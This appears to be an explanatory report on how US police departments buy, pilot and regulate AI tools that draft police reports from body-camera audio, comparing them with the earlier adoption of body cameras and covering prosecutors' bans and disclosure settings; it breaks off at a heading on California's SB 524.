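# Lessons from police body cameras for governing AI-generated official records

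## Body cameras, police reports and AI drafting tools

A body-worn camera is a small camera on a police officer's uniform that records video and sound of encounters with the public. Many police departments made these cameras standard equipment within about a decade, while people inside and outside policing still disagreed about when officers should record, who may watch the footage, how long to keep it and when to release it. Since 2024, AI drafting tools have spread as well. They use the sound from a body-worn camera, or an officer's notes, to write a first version of a police report, which the officer then edits and signs. Governing these tools involves tasks that camera programmes faced earlier, namely buying the technology, writing rules for it, testing it, keeping its logs and disclosing what it produced. How far the experience with cameras applies depends on what a police report does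 and how the software writes one.

### Who reads a police report

A police report is the account an officer files after a crime, arrest, crash or other incident that the department wants on record. Much of it is a form with names, times and offence codes. The rest is the narrative, where the officer describes what happened in free text. The finished report goes into the department's records management system, the database that holds all its reports.

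Most people who rely on a police report did not witness the events it describes. In the United States, a supervisor approves the report, and a prosecutor reads it to decide what charges to bring, if any. A judge may rely on the officer's written account when deciding whether the police had grounds for the arrest. The defence lawyer gets the report through discovery, the duty to share evidence with the other side, and both lawyers have it when they negotiate a guilty plea. At trial, the report is usually not admitted as evidence, and the officer testifies instead, often after rereading it. After a conviction, a probation officer may use it to describe the offence to the sentencing judge.

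An error in an official record can favour either the prosecution or the defence. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, work through the stages of a case in England and Wales, where prosecutors must find enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction before they charge. If a language model adds a detail to a witness statement, that detail may lead prosecutors to bring a charge in a case that is too weak to justify one. In a strong case, the defence may find the addition, use it to discredit the witness and win an acquittal.

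The ACLU (2024), an American civil-liberties group that opposes AI-written police reports, notes that police reports are often the only official account of an incident. Body camera footage has changed this less than one might expect, because few people have time to watch it. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) cites London's year-long camera trial, in which 814 officers made 48,281 recordings totaling 12,212 hours. Officers there reported that prosecutors and follow-up investigators often could not view the footage. A written report takes a few minutes to read, so in practice people rely on it instead of the recording.

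### What a camera captures, and where the footage goes

An officer usually wears the camera on the chest, so the lens points wherever the chest points. It films the person in front of the officer and seldom the officer's face. It misses whatever happens behind the officer or before the officer starts recording. The microphone picks up the wearer more clearly than a quiet speaker across the room. The camera can't record a smell, the heat of a car bonnet or how the officer interpreted a movement.

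After a recording ends, the footage goes to cloud storage, where the department keeps it as evidence. In the best-known system, made by Axon, the camera uploads the audio at once, and the full video often follows when the officer docks the camera at the station. Axon is an Arizona company that also makes the Taser. According to the ACLU, it dominates the markets for body cameras and police cloud storage, and it sells the most prominent drafting tool, Draft One, which it launched in April 2024. Axon's president, Josh Isner, has called Draft One the fastest-adopted product in the company's history, according to CUNY's *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025). Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) reports that departments in Michigan were still considering it in October 2026, with staff shortages a main reason.

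Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, objects to this concentration. A company that sells both police equipment and drafting software has an interest in what reports say about its equipment, and could train its software to omit that equipment or show it favorably. For example, Axon makes the Taser, and its software may help write the account of a Taser's use. The argument is about incentives, and a department could test it by comparing drafts with footage of incidents in which officers used the vendor's products.

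### From sound to text

Speech-recognition software uses a model trained on many hours of transcribed speech to work out the most likely words for each stretch of audio, and a further step assigns each line to a speaker. Police audio makes both tasks hard. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), written largely by Axon engineers, lists vehicle noise, radio chatter and people talking at once, which can lead the software to attribute one person's words to another. Mustafa and Husain ran four AI systems on 27 published British recordings. The best got about 6 words in 100 wrong but matched only 72% of utterances to the right kind of speaker (officer, member of the public or other), and the weakest matched 52%. The recordings lean towards severe, high-profile incidents and none of the four systems is Axon's, so the figures show how difficult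 the material is, not the error rate of a product on sale.

A language model is software that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and users steer it with written instructions called a prompt. In Draft One, the prompt contains a transcript, which speech recognition produces from the audio, and standing instructions for turning it into a police narrative. The tool launched on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon's Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like*, but Kulkarni and colleagues designed the system so that Axon can swap models. Axon's *Draft One Product Card* says the company has turned "creativity" off, which presumably means the setting that lets a model vary its choice of words. That makes the output more consistent but doesn't correct a bad transcript, and a model can write fluent prose from almost any input. Techdirt's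 *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes an AI-generated report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog.

### Draft One, step by step

Matt Gilmore, an Oklahoma City police sergeant and early user, searched for a group of suspects with a dog for nearly an hour. He would normally have spent another 30 to 45 minutes writing the report, but he let the software write the first draft from the sounds and radio chatter on the recording, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024). The steps below follow the May revision of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), using an invented call to illustrate each one.

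Officer Ruiz goes to a flat after a neighbour reports shouting there. A man named Cole opens the door, smelling of alcohol. A woman named Hale is sitting on the sofa. Ruiz asks her whether Cole hit her. Hale looks at Cole and says nothing for six seconds, until Cole says from across the room that nobody hit anybody. Ruiz sees a hole in the kitchen door and asks who made it. Hale points at Cole. Ruiz gives her the number of a support line, makes no arrest and leaves.

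When Ruiz stops the camera, the audio uploads automatically and the software transcribes it. Five minutes after the recording ends, Ruiz can open Draft One and choose the file from a list of the past day's recordings. On the list, the software flags recordings with poor sound.

**Incident type and length.** Ruiz picks "domestic dispute" from a menu, then "no charge" and "no arrest". These answers determine whether the tool can draft the report. A department can block drafting for any type of incident, and Axon's default settings block it for felonies and any incident where an officer made an arrest. If Cole had been arrested, drafting would have required a change to the settings. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, the answers are not used in the drafting itself, so that the text reflects only the evidence in the transcript. This is less true for departments that also use Axon's records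 system, where the draft includes whatever the officer has already entered in the rest of the form. Ruiz then chooses a length, with options ranging from around 200 words to 600–800 words.

**Missing details.** The software analyses the transcript and suggests details the officer might add, each with a text box. Below the suggestions is a larger space for typed or dictated notes. In a customer newsletter, Axon (2025) presents such additions as a way to supply sights and other sensory details that the audio did not capture. According to the guide, officers should treat the notes as an informal memo, which the software will polish and work into the narrative. Axon does not store the notes. Ruiz types that Cole smelled of alcohol and that the kitchen door had a hole in it, but forgets to mention the pointing and the silence. An officer in a hurry can skip this screen.

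**The first draft.** The software writes the draft in the first person unless the department has chosen otherwise. It might read, "I asked Hale whether Cole had hit her. Cole denied it." If the software attributed Cole's line to Hale, the draft will have Hale denying it. Neither version includes her six seconds of silence. Where the audio shows a gap, the software leaves a bracketed [INSERT] statement. One might well follow Ruiz's unanswered question about the door, and Ruiz can fill it in by writing that Hale pointed at Cole. Kulkarni and colleagues count these brackets as a safeguard because nobody can submit a report that still contains one, but the digital-rights group EFF points out that an officer can also delete them. A bracket is likely only where the transcript shows signs that something is missing. Without Ruiz's typed note, nothing in the draft would have indicated the smell.

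**Edit, sign and copy.** Ruiz can ask for a shorter or longer version, discard the draft, or insert it and edit it beside the transcript and the footage. Some departments also make officers remove planted errors or change a minimum share of the words. Ruiz then types a full name under an acknowledgement. In its standard wording, the officer declares that the narrative is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events" and that they are willing to testify to it. Ruiz must sign before copying the whole text into the department's records management system or, if the department uses Axon's system, submitting it to a supervisor. However, an officer can highlight passages and copy them 250 characters at a time, up to half the draft, before the signature box appears.

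Ruiz's finished narrative combines what the microphone recorded with what Ruiz remembered, all in the same tone, so a prosecutor cannot tell from the text which sentences came from which source. Someone who watches the footage can check the words and may notice the pause, but nobody can check the smell.

Axon's guide advises officers to address much of this at the scene by describing aloud what they observe and decide, repeating back what people tell them and, because the tool supports only English, translating aloud. If Ruiz had said that Hale was pointing at Cole, the transcript would have included the gesture. This advice closes part of the gap, but it also makes the officer's spoken interpretation part of the evidence, and the draft then repeats that interpretation as though it were a fact about the event.

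Draft One can also produce a narrative without a recording of the event. If the department allows it, an officer can press "Continue without evidence" on the opening screen and answer general prompts by typing or talking. The resulting narrative has the same style as one drafted from a recording, but its only source is the officer's memory.

### Sound, video and the competition

Draft One still worked from sound alone in the autumn of 2026. EFF had reported in 2025 that it did not process the video, and Axon warns in the May 2026 guide that a draft can include only what someone said aloud and what the officer adds. When Axon (2026) announced its Body 5 camera on October 24, it again described Draft One as turning body-camera audio into drafts. According to the July release notes from Axon (2026), a search tool in early testing finds weapons, vehicles and clothing in a case's images and video,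 but Axon offers it for sifting evidence, not for writing reports. Drafting from video as well would capture Hale's pointing finger if it was in the frame, but it would also introduce new errors. In Mustafa and Husain's test, the footage did not support 14% of the events that the best system described.

Rival products differ mainly in where the drafting takes place. Mark43, which sells records systems to police, builds its Report AI into the software officers already use to file reports (Mark43, 2026). *A Clearer Picture* (Peluso, 2026) describes an AI assistant that LexisNexis has added to its desk reporting system. Axon has also moved beyond narratives with Form One, which uses camera transcripts and dictation to suggest entries for a report's structured fields. The officer can accept, edit or ignore each suggestion, according to Axon's *Detailed Use Case Description*. Rules written only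 for narratives would not cover such a tool.

### A recording and a statement

A camera records an event, while a drafting tool composes a statement about an event that an officer then adopts. This difference is easy to overstate. Footage is not neutral either, because the officer decides when to start recording and where to stand. Mustafa and Husain caution that a claim the footage supports is faithful to the recording but not necessarily to what happened. Reports were also not always wholly in an officer's own words before AI, since officers have long used templates and stock phrases, and supervisors have long sent reports back for changes.

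The software changes the officer's task from deciding what belongs in the account to noticing what is missing from a draft that already reads as complete. The officer must then vouch for that account in the first person. A lawyer who doubts the footage of Ruiz's call can play it in court and let the jurors count the six seconds themselves. To challenge the sentence about Hale's denial, the lawyer has to question Ruiz, and by then the draft may have shaped much of what Ruiz remembers about the evening.

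## Deciding to buy, and how cameras became standard equipment

American police departments took up body cameras in two bursts, each after a death at the hands of police that led to nationwide protests. Before then, cameras were experimental. Police in Plymouth, England, tried head-mounted ones in 2006. In a survey for *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026), a few American agencies reported having cameras as early as 2001. *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (Seacrest and Snider, 2025) instead dates the first American pilot to 2012, and credits early reports of steep falls in complaints and use of force, the best known from a trial in Rialto, California, with starting the wave of buying.

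### Two waves of buying

Estimates of how many police departments used body cameras before 2014 differ widely. Ballotpedia's *Police body camera use in the United States* quotes a Washington Post report that only a few dozen departments, most of them small, had camera programmes. *An Estimated 32 Percent of Local Police Departments Were Using Body-Worn Cameras*, from the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics, puts the 2013 figure at nearly 4,000. The bureau counted any department that gave cameras to at least some officers, so one that had bought a single camera to try out would qualify. This probably explains much of the difference.

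In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black 18-year-old. No video showed the shooting, and witnesses gave conflicting accounts. Washington, D.C., New York and Los Angeles soon started camera pilots. On December 1 the Obama administration announced a $75 million plan to help buy up to 50,000 cameras over three years, with a 50% federal match for what states and cities spent. That comes to a one-time payment of $1,500 per camera, while departments would have to pay the running costs for as long as they used the cameras.

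By September 2015 the Justice Department had given $23.2 million to 73 agencies in 32 states, or about $318,000 each. Justice & Security Strategies, the company that runs a later programme for small, rural and tribal agencies, has awarded more than $23.7 million to 850 agencies, about $28,000 each. Federal grants came with conditions. In the survey by Henry and colleagues, which the same company commissioned, 60% of agencies with cameras had bought them without any grant.

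By 2016, 47% of agencies had cameras, as Hyland (2018) reported in *Body-Worn Cameras in Law Enforcement Agencies, 2016* for the Bureau of Justice Statistics. This count included sheriffs, state police and local departments, even those that were only testing cameras. Agencies with cameras had 29 in service for every 100 officers. About 80% of departments with 500 or more officers had cameras, but 85% of those with cameras were still running a pilot or had equipped only part of the force.

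The bureau's figure for local departments rose to 62% in 2020. Sheriffs' offices were at 68%, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Sheriffs’ Offices, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020* (2023). In May 2020 a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd, and a second burst of buying ran until 2022. Agencies in 20 states told Henry and colleagues that their state now required cameras. By 2025, 92% of the 699 agencies that answered the survey had them. Only 28% of the agencies contacted replied, and those with cameras may have been more likely to reply, so the true share is probably lower. Cost was the usual obstacle for the 59 respondents without cameras. Few objected to cameras in principle, and only five said they saw no clear benefit.

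### What the buyers wanted

Protesters wanted cameras as a check on the police, but departments had other aims as well. Hyland's survey let agencies choose every reason that applied. Officer safety came first at 82%, followed by fewer or more quickly resolved complaints (81%), better evidence (79%) and lower liability (78%). Accountability came fifth, at 73%. Only 34% chose reducing the use of force, though 63% of the largest local departments did.

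A department can pursue all these aims at once until a recording shows an officer in the wrong. Suppose a man complains that an officer shoved him. If the video shows no shove, it settles the complaint, protects the officer and may prevent a lawsuit against the city. If it shows one, the man's lawyer can use it as evidence. A department that bought cameras to limit its liability has a reason to keep that video private, while one that bought them for accountability has a reason to release it. The prosecutor may want to withhold it until trial.

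Officers were wary at first. Seacrest and Snider cite surveys in which more than half feared that cameras would limit their discretion, invite public criticism or miss the context of a fast-moving event. Their views improved as recordings cleared colleagues of false accusations. By 2025, 98% of agencies with cameras agreed that the cameras protected officers from unwarranted complaints, and 97% that they supplied reliable evidence. Fewer (67%) agreed that cameras had helped to identify misconduct that might otherwise have been missed. The agencies rated prosecutors as the strongest supporters of their programmes, with officers next, ahead of the public. Prospective buyers should treat these ratings as agencies' opinions of their own purchases rather than independent evidence.

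### A free year, then a subscription

In April 2017 Taser International renamed itself Axon and offered every police officer in the United States a free body camera for a year. The camera came with mounts, a docking station for uploading, a storage licence and online training, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Agencies could not accept the offer while Axon was bidding in one of their competitive tenders. After the free year, a department could return the cameras or buy them, according to Olumhense's *Taser changes name, will give every cop a free body cam*.

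After a year, a department could easily return the cameras, but a year of its evidence would be in Axon's storage and its officers would be used to Axon's equipment. The chief would also have to tell the public why the cameras were going away. The offer would also benefit Axon by giving it more data for developing AI products, according to a press report relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Axon's founder, Rick Smith, was already promoting cameras as a way of "reducing the need for endless paperwork" seven years before Draft One.

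Storage makes cameras a continuing expense. Among agencies with cameras, 73% keep their footage in an outside company's cloud, as do 88% of those with more than 100 officers. The bill depends on how long a department must keep each recording. Henry and colleagues asked about a traffic stop that ended in a written warning, and 31% of agencies said they would keep the footage for between one and five years. A department that keeps such footage for two years is always paying to store two years of routine patrols, including those filmed on cameras it has since thrown away. When asked what might prevent them from continuing their programmes, 70% of agencies worried about the cost of managing digital evidence and 63% about replacing cameras. Only 4% worried that the cameras were not delivering the expected benefits.

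### What one contract buys

In November 2025 the city council of Rialto, where the early trial took place, voted unanimously for a nine-year, $14.3 million package from Axon, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. The package included body-camera software that translates more than 50 languages, AI-written reports, surveillance cameras with AI search, and drones. The price averages about $1.59 million a year.

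That single figure covers everything, and a council member would need a breakdown to judge it. Hardware wears out, and a city can replace it with another maker's. Storage costs tend to rise with the volume of recordings, and a city that wants to leave its vendor must first move its evidence. A drafting licence can lapse without loss of evidence and is probably a small part of the total. The local weekly New Times reported that Draft One would cost Grover Beach, a small Californian city, $65 per officer per month. At that rate, drafting for 100 officers would cost $78,000 a year, about a twentieth of Rialto's annual payment. Councillors could easily approve an item of that size without discussing it.

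The vendor's price doesn't include staff time, and redaction takes a lot of it. Before releasing footage, an employee has to find and obscure faces, number plates and private details. Henry and colleagues asked agencies how long this would take for a 30-minute traffic stop that two officers had filmed. About 41% said one to two hours, and 24% said three to four. A department with 20 such requests a month would spend 360 hours a year on redaction if each took an hour and a half, or 840 hours, about two-fifths of a full-time job, if each took three and a half. Most agencies receive fewer than ten requests a month, but the 5% that receive 50 or more could need a full-time employee. Software can do part of the work, and 45% of agencies already use it, but it requires another paid licence.

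### Drafting tools follow the same route

Demand for AI-written police reports came from inside police departments rather than from public protest, and the usual reason is a shortage of officers. Staffing fell by 5.5% between 2020 and 2024 and was still below its 2020 level in 2025, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing*. Smith told investors in 2025 that understaffed departments were moving money from hiring to technology, and that at least half of a police department's workload could be automated. In Pima County, Arizona, the deputies' union helped defeat a $45 million, ten-year Axon contract, partly because it feared that shift from hiring to technology. The union's president called Smith's estimate absurd.

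A staffing shortage is a weak reason to sign a long contract, because the shortage can end before the contract does. In 2024 the departments in the same staffing data hired 12.5% more officers than in 2019. In October 2026 the assistant chief in Portage, Michigan, told Daily Press that Draft One was saving hours and letting officers do more in the community. The department was fully staffed at the time, for the first time in 20 years. For a department like Portage's, the case for buying the tool depends entirely on whether it saves time.

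**Pilots.** Departments began with trials, as they had with cameras, but set very different limits. In Oklahoma City, prosecutors advised caution, and in 2024 the police used Draft One only for minor incidents without an arrest. Fortune reported that in Lafayette, Indiana, every officer could use it for any case. Fort Collins, Colorado, gave it first to about 70 officers and then to all officers. Boulder, also in Colorado, started with minor incidents. After meeting the city's police oversight panel and consulting prosecutors, who were impressed by the reports, Boulder's chief extended the tool to all incidents, including a sexual assault case, according to a newsletter from the COPS Office, the Justice Department's community policing office.

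Prosecutors were the strongest supporters of cameras, but they are divided over AI-drafted reports. In Michigan, Wayne County's prosecutor, Kym Worthy, has warned police chiefs that AI errors can jeopardise cases and is writing a policy for the county. A department that buys an AI tool before its prosecutor has taken a position may be unable to use it for arrest reports.

Axon could offer AI report drafting to departments that already used it to record and store their footage. According to Miller in *Can AI help police do their jobs?*, Fresno, California, began using Axon's cameras in 2015 and later started drafting reports with its software. Axon has contracts with 17,000 law enforcement agencies, and antitrust challenges to its market dominance have failed, Proof News reports. Axon's president told KVIA, a Texas television station, that almost every department in the country uses at least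 one of the company's products.

When the camera and Taser contract in Kennewick, Washington, was about to expire, the police found that a new one would cost about the same with or without the AI features. They took the features but have not switched them on, because they have not decided whether officers may use AI drafting for arrests or only for lesser matters such as a reported theft. When an extra product costs almost nothing, buyers no longer have the price as a reason to ask whether it is worth having, and the Kennewick police are asking that only after signing the contract.

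Manchester, New Hampshire, was the first department in the country to use Draft One. It ran a six-week trial with 87 officers, half of whom had the software. The officers thought it was faster, but the measurements showed no difference, and the department dropped it in 2024, according to Techdirt. Lieutenant Matthew Barter, who worked on the study, recalled that Axon's software engineers were eager to find out why it hadn't saved time, but its sales staff were less interested.

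Manchester went on to try another AI drafting tool, PoliceNarratives.AI, which starts from the officer's own account, according to Manchester Ink Link's *Manchester Police testing new AI software as possible time-saver for officers*. The officer works through a checklist for the type of incident, dictates the details and edits the resulting draft. Barter prefers it because officers control what goes in. It costs $30 per officer per month, or $63,000 a year for the roughly 175 officers Barter has in mind. Draft One would cost $136,500 a year for the same group at the price quoted to Grover Beach.

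Anchorage, Alaska, did not continue with AI report writing after a free 90-day trial ended in late November 2024. Deputy Chief Gina Burington told a city Assembly committee that the department had not found the significant time savings it had hoped for. Early reported in *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024) that officers had to spend time reviewing the drafts and adding what they had seen but not said aloud. Burington left open a return to AI as the technology improves. Grover Beach also completed a pilot and decided that the price was too high.

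As of 2026, no public count exists of the departments that use AI drafting, and Axon declined to give KVIA a number for Draft One. The survey by Henry and colleagues found that 3% of agencies with cameras had adopted AI software to review footage, but it did not ask about software that writes reports. Axon says that Draft One handled 100,000 incident reports in its first year. Its "AI Era" plan, which bundles its AI products, brought in $750 million of bookings in 2025, about a tenth of the company's total. In the third quarter of 2026, Axon's annual recurring revenue from software and services reached about $1.75 billion, 40% more than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Axon Enterprise Q3 2026* (2026). That total includes storage and every other subscription, so it is a better measure of how much customers depend on Axon than of how much they use AI drafting.

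### Where a buyer can still say no

A department or its council has several chances to refuse, and refusing generally becomes harder with each one.

- Before a free trial, the department can decline, or write down which result would end the trial. Anchorage went in expecting significant time savings and could tell when they did not appear.
- At the end of a trial, it can walk away, as Anchorage and Grover Beach did. It keeps more freedom if no open case depends on the vendor's system.
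- When a camera contract comes up for renewal, it can ask for separate prices and for the right to cancel drafting without losing storage.
- At the council vote, elected members can reject the whole package. Pima County's proposal failed, while Rialto's passed without a dissenting vote.
- After signing, the police can leave the feature off, as in Kennewick, or restrict it to minor incidents, as in Oklahoma City. They may still be paying for it.

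In *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, advises agencies to settle most of this before they buy. Each agency should write a plan that covers product choice, training, disclosure and access to intermediate data. It should refuse any product whose maker can train models on what officers enter, and forbid officers to use public chatbots for reports. It should then deploy the software in phases, starting with a small group of willing officers and, for example, traffic incidents, and assess each phase before starting the next. The Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center (2025) similarly advised the city of Berkeley, California, that if its police proposed such software, the city should wait for more research or design a pilot with a research institution as part of a tiered rollout.

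A pilot of that kind costs money even when the software is free, because somebody has to design it, measure the results and check the drafts. The main argument for paying is that the department controls the test. In a free trial, the vendor usually sets the length and has no interest in measuring anything that might lose it the sale. A department that pays can choose a comparison group, try two products side by side and publish the result. It may also need to run its own test, because researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that error rates varied between products and between types of report, according to the Federation's memo. The department could lose far more on a contract than it would spend on a test. Nine years of Draft One for 175 officers, at $65 a month each, would cost about $1.2 million.

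The Federation argues against a paid pilot because a single department has little reason to bear the cost of knowledge that would serve some 18,000 agencies, and it wants the Justice Department to fund the research instead. A federal grant paid for Manchester's test of PoliceNarratives.AI. A pilot also puts AI drafts into real cases. The memo quotes a warning from prosecutors in King County, Washington, who had seen an otherwise excellent report refer to an officer who was never at the scene. Defence lawyers could raise such an error for years whenever the officer who signed the report testifies.

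Agency size is the harder limit on running a pilot. Manchester could compare two groups of more than 40 officers each, but about three-quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers in total. Most would have to run a pilot jointly with neighbouring agencies or rely on someone else's.

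## Writing the rules for cameras and for AI reports

Agencies too small to run their own pilots rarely write their own rules from scratch. Many agencies buy them from Lexipol, a private company that sells ready-made policy manuals. The law professors Ingrid Eagly and Joanna Schwartz found in 2018 that more than 3,000 public safety agencies in 35 states had contracts with Lexipol. Police chiefs, the Justice Department, unions, manufacturers and state legislatures also shaped the rules for body cameras, and many departments were using cameras before those rules reached them.

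### Who wrote the camera rules

In July 2013 the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), an organisation of police chiefs, surveyed agencies about body cameras. Of the 63 that used them, nearly a third had no written camera policy, and many chiefs blamed a lack of guidance. In September 2014 PERF published *Implementing a Body-Worn Camera Program*, a guide it wrote for the Justice Department. The guide recommended that officers record all calls for service and law enforcement encounters, but ask crime victims for consent before filming an interview.

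Officers in Ferguson began wearing cameras about three weeks after Michael Brown's death, using about 50 that two companies had donated. That was too soon for the department to consult residents on the rules. New York's police took longer. In 2016 they published a draft policy, and the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, collected comments on it. Most of the roughly 25,000 people who filled in a questionnaire objected to letting officers watch footage before writing a report, though these respondents had chosen to take part and may not have been typical New Yorkers. The department largely kept the rule letting officers watch footage first, but it published its reasons.

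An agency that received a Justice Department camera grant could spend only a small part of it until reviewers had approved the agency's camera policy. The reviewers checked that the policy covered a list of topics, such as activation (when officers must switch the camera on) and retention (how long footage is kept), but let the agency decide the rule on each.

In 2016 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, and Upturn, a technology research organisation, scored the body camera policies of 50 police departments against eight criteria. These included publishing the policy, limiting officers' discretion over when to record, letting people who file complaints see the footage, and restricting facial recognition. No department met all eight, and none made officers write every report before watching the footage. The groups chose the criteria themselves,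 and PERF's guide had recommended letting officers watch the footage first. A department therefore sometimes scored low because its policy left a subject out, and sometimes because it followed PERF's advice.

Unions influenced the rules through bargaining and, in Boston, through the courts. The city and its patrol officers' union agreed in 2016 on a voluntary pilot, but no officer volunteered. When the police commissioner assigned 100 officers to wear cameras, the union sued, but a judge let the pilot go ahead.

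Manufacturers made some of the rules by choosing default settings. Axon's cameras keep a buffer of recent video and, by default, add the 30 seconds before the officer presses record, without sound. In 2017 the buffer on a Baltimore officer's camera captured the officer placing drugs in a yard and walking away, before switching the camera on and finding them. The officer said the video showed a re-enactment of a genuine find, but a court convicted the officer of fabricating evidence. A department can shorten the buffer or turn it off, and a city council reading the department's policy might never learn of the change.

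State legislatures mostly acted after police departments had started buying cameras. In June 2015 South Carolina became the first state to require them, subject to funding. Illinois set conditions that year for any agency that chose to use them. California's Penal Code section 832.18, also from 2015, lists storage practices for agencies to consider when they write their policies. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), these include a ban on unauthorised access to footage, with sanctions for staff who post it on social media. Colorado went furthest with a 2020 law that lets an investigator or a civil court infer, when an officer fails to switch on a camera as required, that the missing footage would have shown misconduct. Most camera rules let the department decide what happens to an officer who breaks them.

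### Settings as policy

Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project, speaking about police AI in 6abc's *Living with A.I*, criticized a "deploy first, find safeguards later mentality". Officers can start using AI before safeguards exist even if their department buys nothing, as happened in Seattle. In August 2024 someone complained to the city's police watchdog that a sergeant was using ChatGPT, Grammarly and other AI tools to help write internal reports. The sergeant admitted using AI but denied entering sensitive information. The department had cautioned officers against unsecured tools but had no AI policy of its own, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025).

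Draft One comes with a settings menu that serves as a department's policy on AI reports until the department writes its own. An administrator can limit the types of incident the software is used for, have it insert deliberate errors into drafts, and decide whether it adds a footer disclosing that AI wrote the draft. The settings in rival products play the same role. Mark43 lets each agency choose which AI features to enable and who may use them, and dozens of agencies were using, testing or evaluating its features by June 2026, according to Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026).

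The disclosure footer, which Axon recommends but does not require, has attracted the most attention. The journalist Tekendra Parmar reported in Mother Jones, using government documents, that police in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, deliberately switched it off. Ferguson cites this investigation in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) adds that the missing notices could leave both prosecutors and defence lawyers unaware that AI had written a report.

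Turning off the footer also made it harder for departments to find their own AI-drafted reports. When EFF asked Lafayette for its AI-drafted reports, the police replied that they could not list them. A sergeant in Frederick, Colorado, told Axon that the department could pick out its AI-drafted reports while the footer was on, but not after turning it off. In Palm Beach County, Florida, where the sheriff requires a disclosure at the end of the narrative, a records manager found all of them by searching for the words "Draft One". The sheriff also forbids using the tool for incidents that involve a criminal charge, while Lafayette, which could not list its AI-drafted reports, let officers use it for any case.

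A written policy usually needs a chief's approval, and California requires local agencies to post theirs online. But an administrator can change a setting in seconds, and some agencies told EFF that their settings were exempt from public records laws, though Campbell, California, gave EFF a screenshot showing that it had selected the default footer and acknowledgement. The simplest remedy is to copy the settings into the written policy and require the same approval to change either.

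Vendors can also influence reports through training. According to the ACLU, Vigilant, which sells number-plate readers, used a slideshow that advised officers to leave its equipment out of their reports where they could. Vigilant left the decision to each agency and said that describing the technology might teach offenders how to defeat it. But the advice encouraged officers to hide from readers how police had found a suspect. A drafting tool's standing instructions could also keep that information out of reports.

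### Prosecutors who refuse AI narratives

Daniel Clark, a chief deputy in the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office, sent a memo to Seattle-area police chiefs on September 25, 2024, five months after Draft One's launch. Some agencies had asked whether they could use Draft One. Clark answered that the office would not accept any narrative an officer had produced with AI assistance. GeekWire obtained the memo through a public records request.

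Clark objected to public chatbots mainly on privacy grounds, since entering case information into them breaches the FBI's security rules for criminal justice data. Draft One met those rules, so Clark objected to it because of what might happen in court. An officer must certify the report under penalty of perjury, and a busy officer could easily miss a small error, such as the mention of a colleague who was not present, which the office had already found in one report. If the officer then testifies that the report is accurate, the defence can prove otherwise. If the officer blames the software, Draft One keeps no draft that would show whether the mistake came from the software or the officer.

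Under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in Brady v. Maryland, prosecutors must give the defence evidence that helps it, including evidence that a police witness has been dishonest. Clark warned that officers who certified false reports could face such disclosures and would have no way to show that they had overlooked an error rather than lied.

Axon replied that it had calibrated the model to minimise speculation and that an officer must review and approve every report. This does not answer Clark's point that officers would miss things even when they reviewed the draft. But Clark gave only one example and no error rate, and complained that Axon did not measure one either. Much of the argument would also be weaker if the software kept the draft.

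The ban is hard to enforce. Clark acknowledged that AI was already part of everyday products such as Google Translate, but did not say how much help would count as "assistance". An officer can copy passages out of Draft One before reaching the signature box, and a prosecutor cannot tell from the text of an unmarked report where it came from. The ban therefore depends on police chiefs keeping the feature switched off.

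In 2026, Connecticut Chief State's Attorney Patrick Griffin imposed a moratorium on using AI programs "to draft, author and/or narrate criminal reports", with the support of the police chiefs' association and the State Police. He objected that officers would be "essentially swearing under oath to what a computer believes it heard" (Mahony, *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software*). His main fear was that the software would attribute words to the wrong speaker and that someone would go to prison for them.

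The president of the chiefs' association estimated that fewer than five Connecticut departments had explored AI drafting by then, so the pause disrupted little. New Haven had bought Draft One and was testing it on low-priority calls without an arrest. The State Police had signed a ten-year, $120 million contract with Axon that included the software as a relatively small item. Their purchasing officer, Captain Ryan Maynard, defended the software by arguing that it works only from the recording. "It is not going to fill in gaps," he told the Hartford Courant. The draft from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog, shows the weakness in that argument. The recording had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the software treated the film's sound as part of the event.

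Other prosecutors have let police use the tool within limits instead of banning it. Oklahoma City restricted it to minor incidents without an arrest, which confined errors to the cases where they would do least damage, though a minor report can matter later. Officer Ruiz's hypothetical visit to Hale and Cole ended without an arrest and would have qualified under Oklahoma City's rule. If Cole were charged a year later with assaulting Hale, a prosecutor would look for that report and might find in it a denial that Hale never made.

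The conditions can also vary within one metropolitan area. By October 2025, three departments around Minneapolis and St Paul were using Draft One and some prosecutors had voiced concerns, according to MPR News' *Here's how one Twin Cities police department is using AI* (2025). A police department with a sceptical prosecutor has to settle whether AI-drafted reports are acceptable before the first one reaches a charging lawyer. Otherwise it may have to withdraw reports or ask officers to rewrite them from memory.

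### California's SB 524, clause by clause

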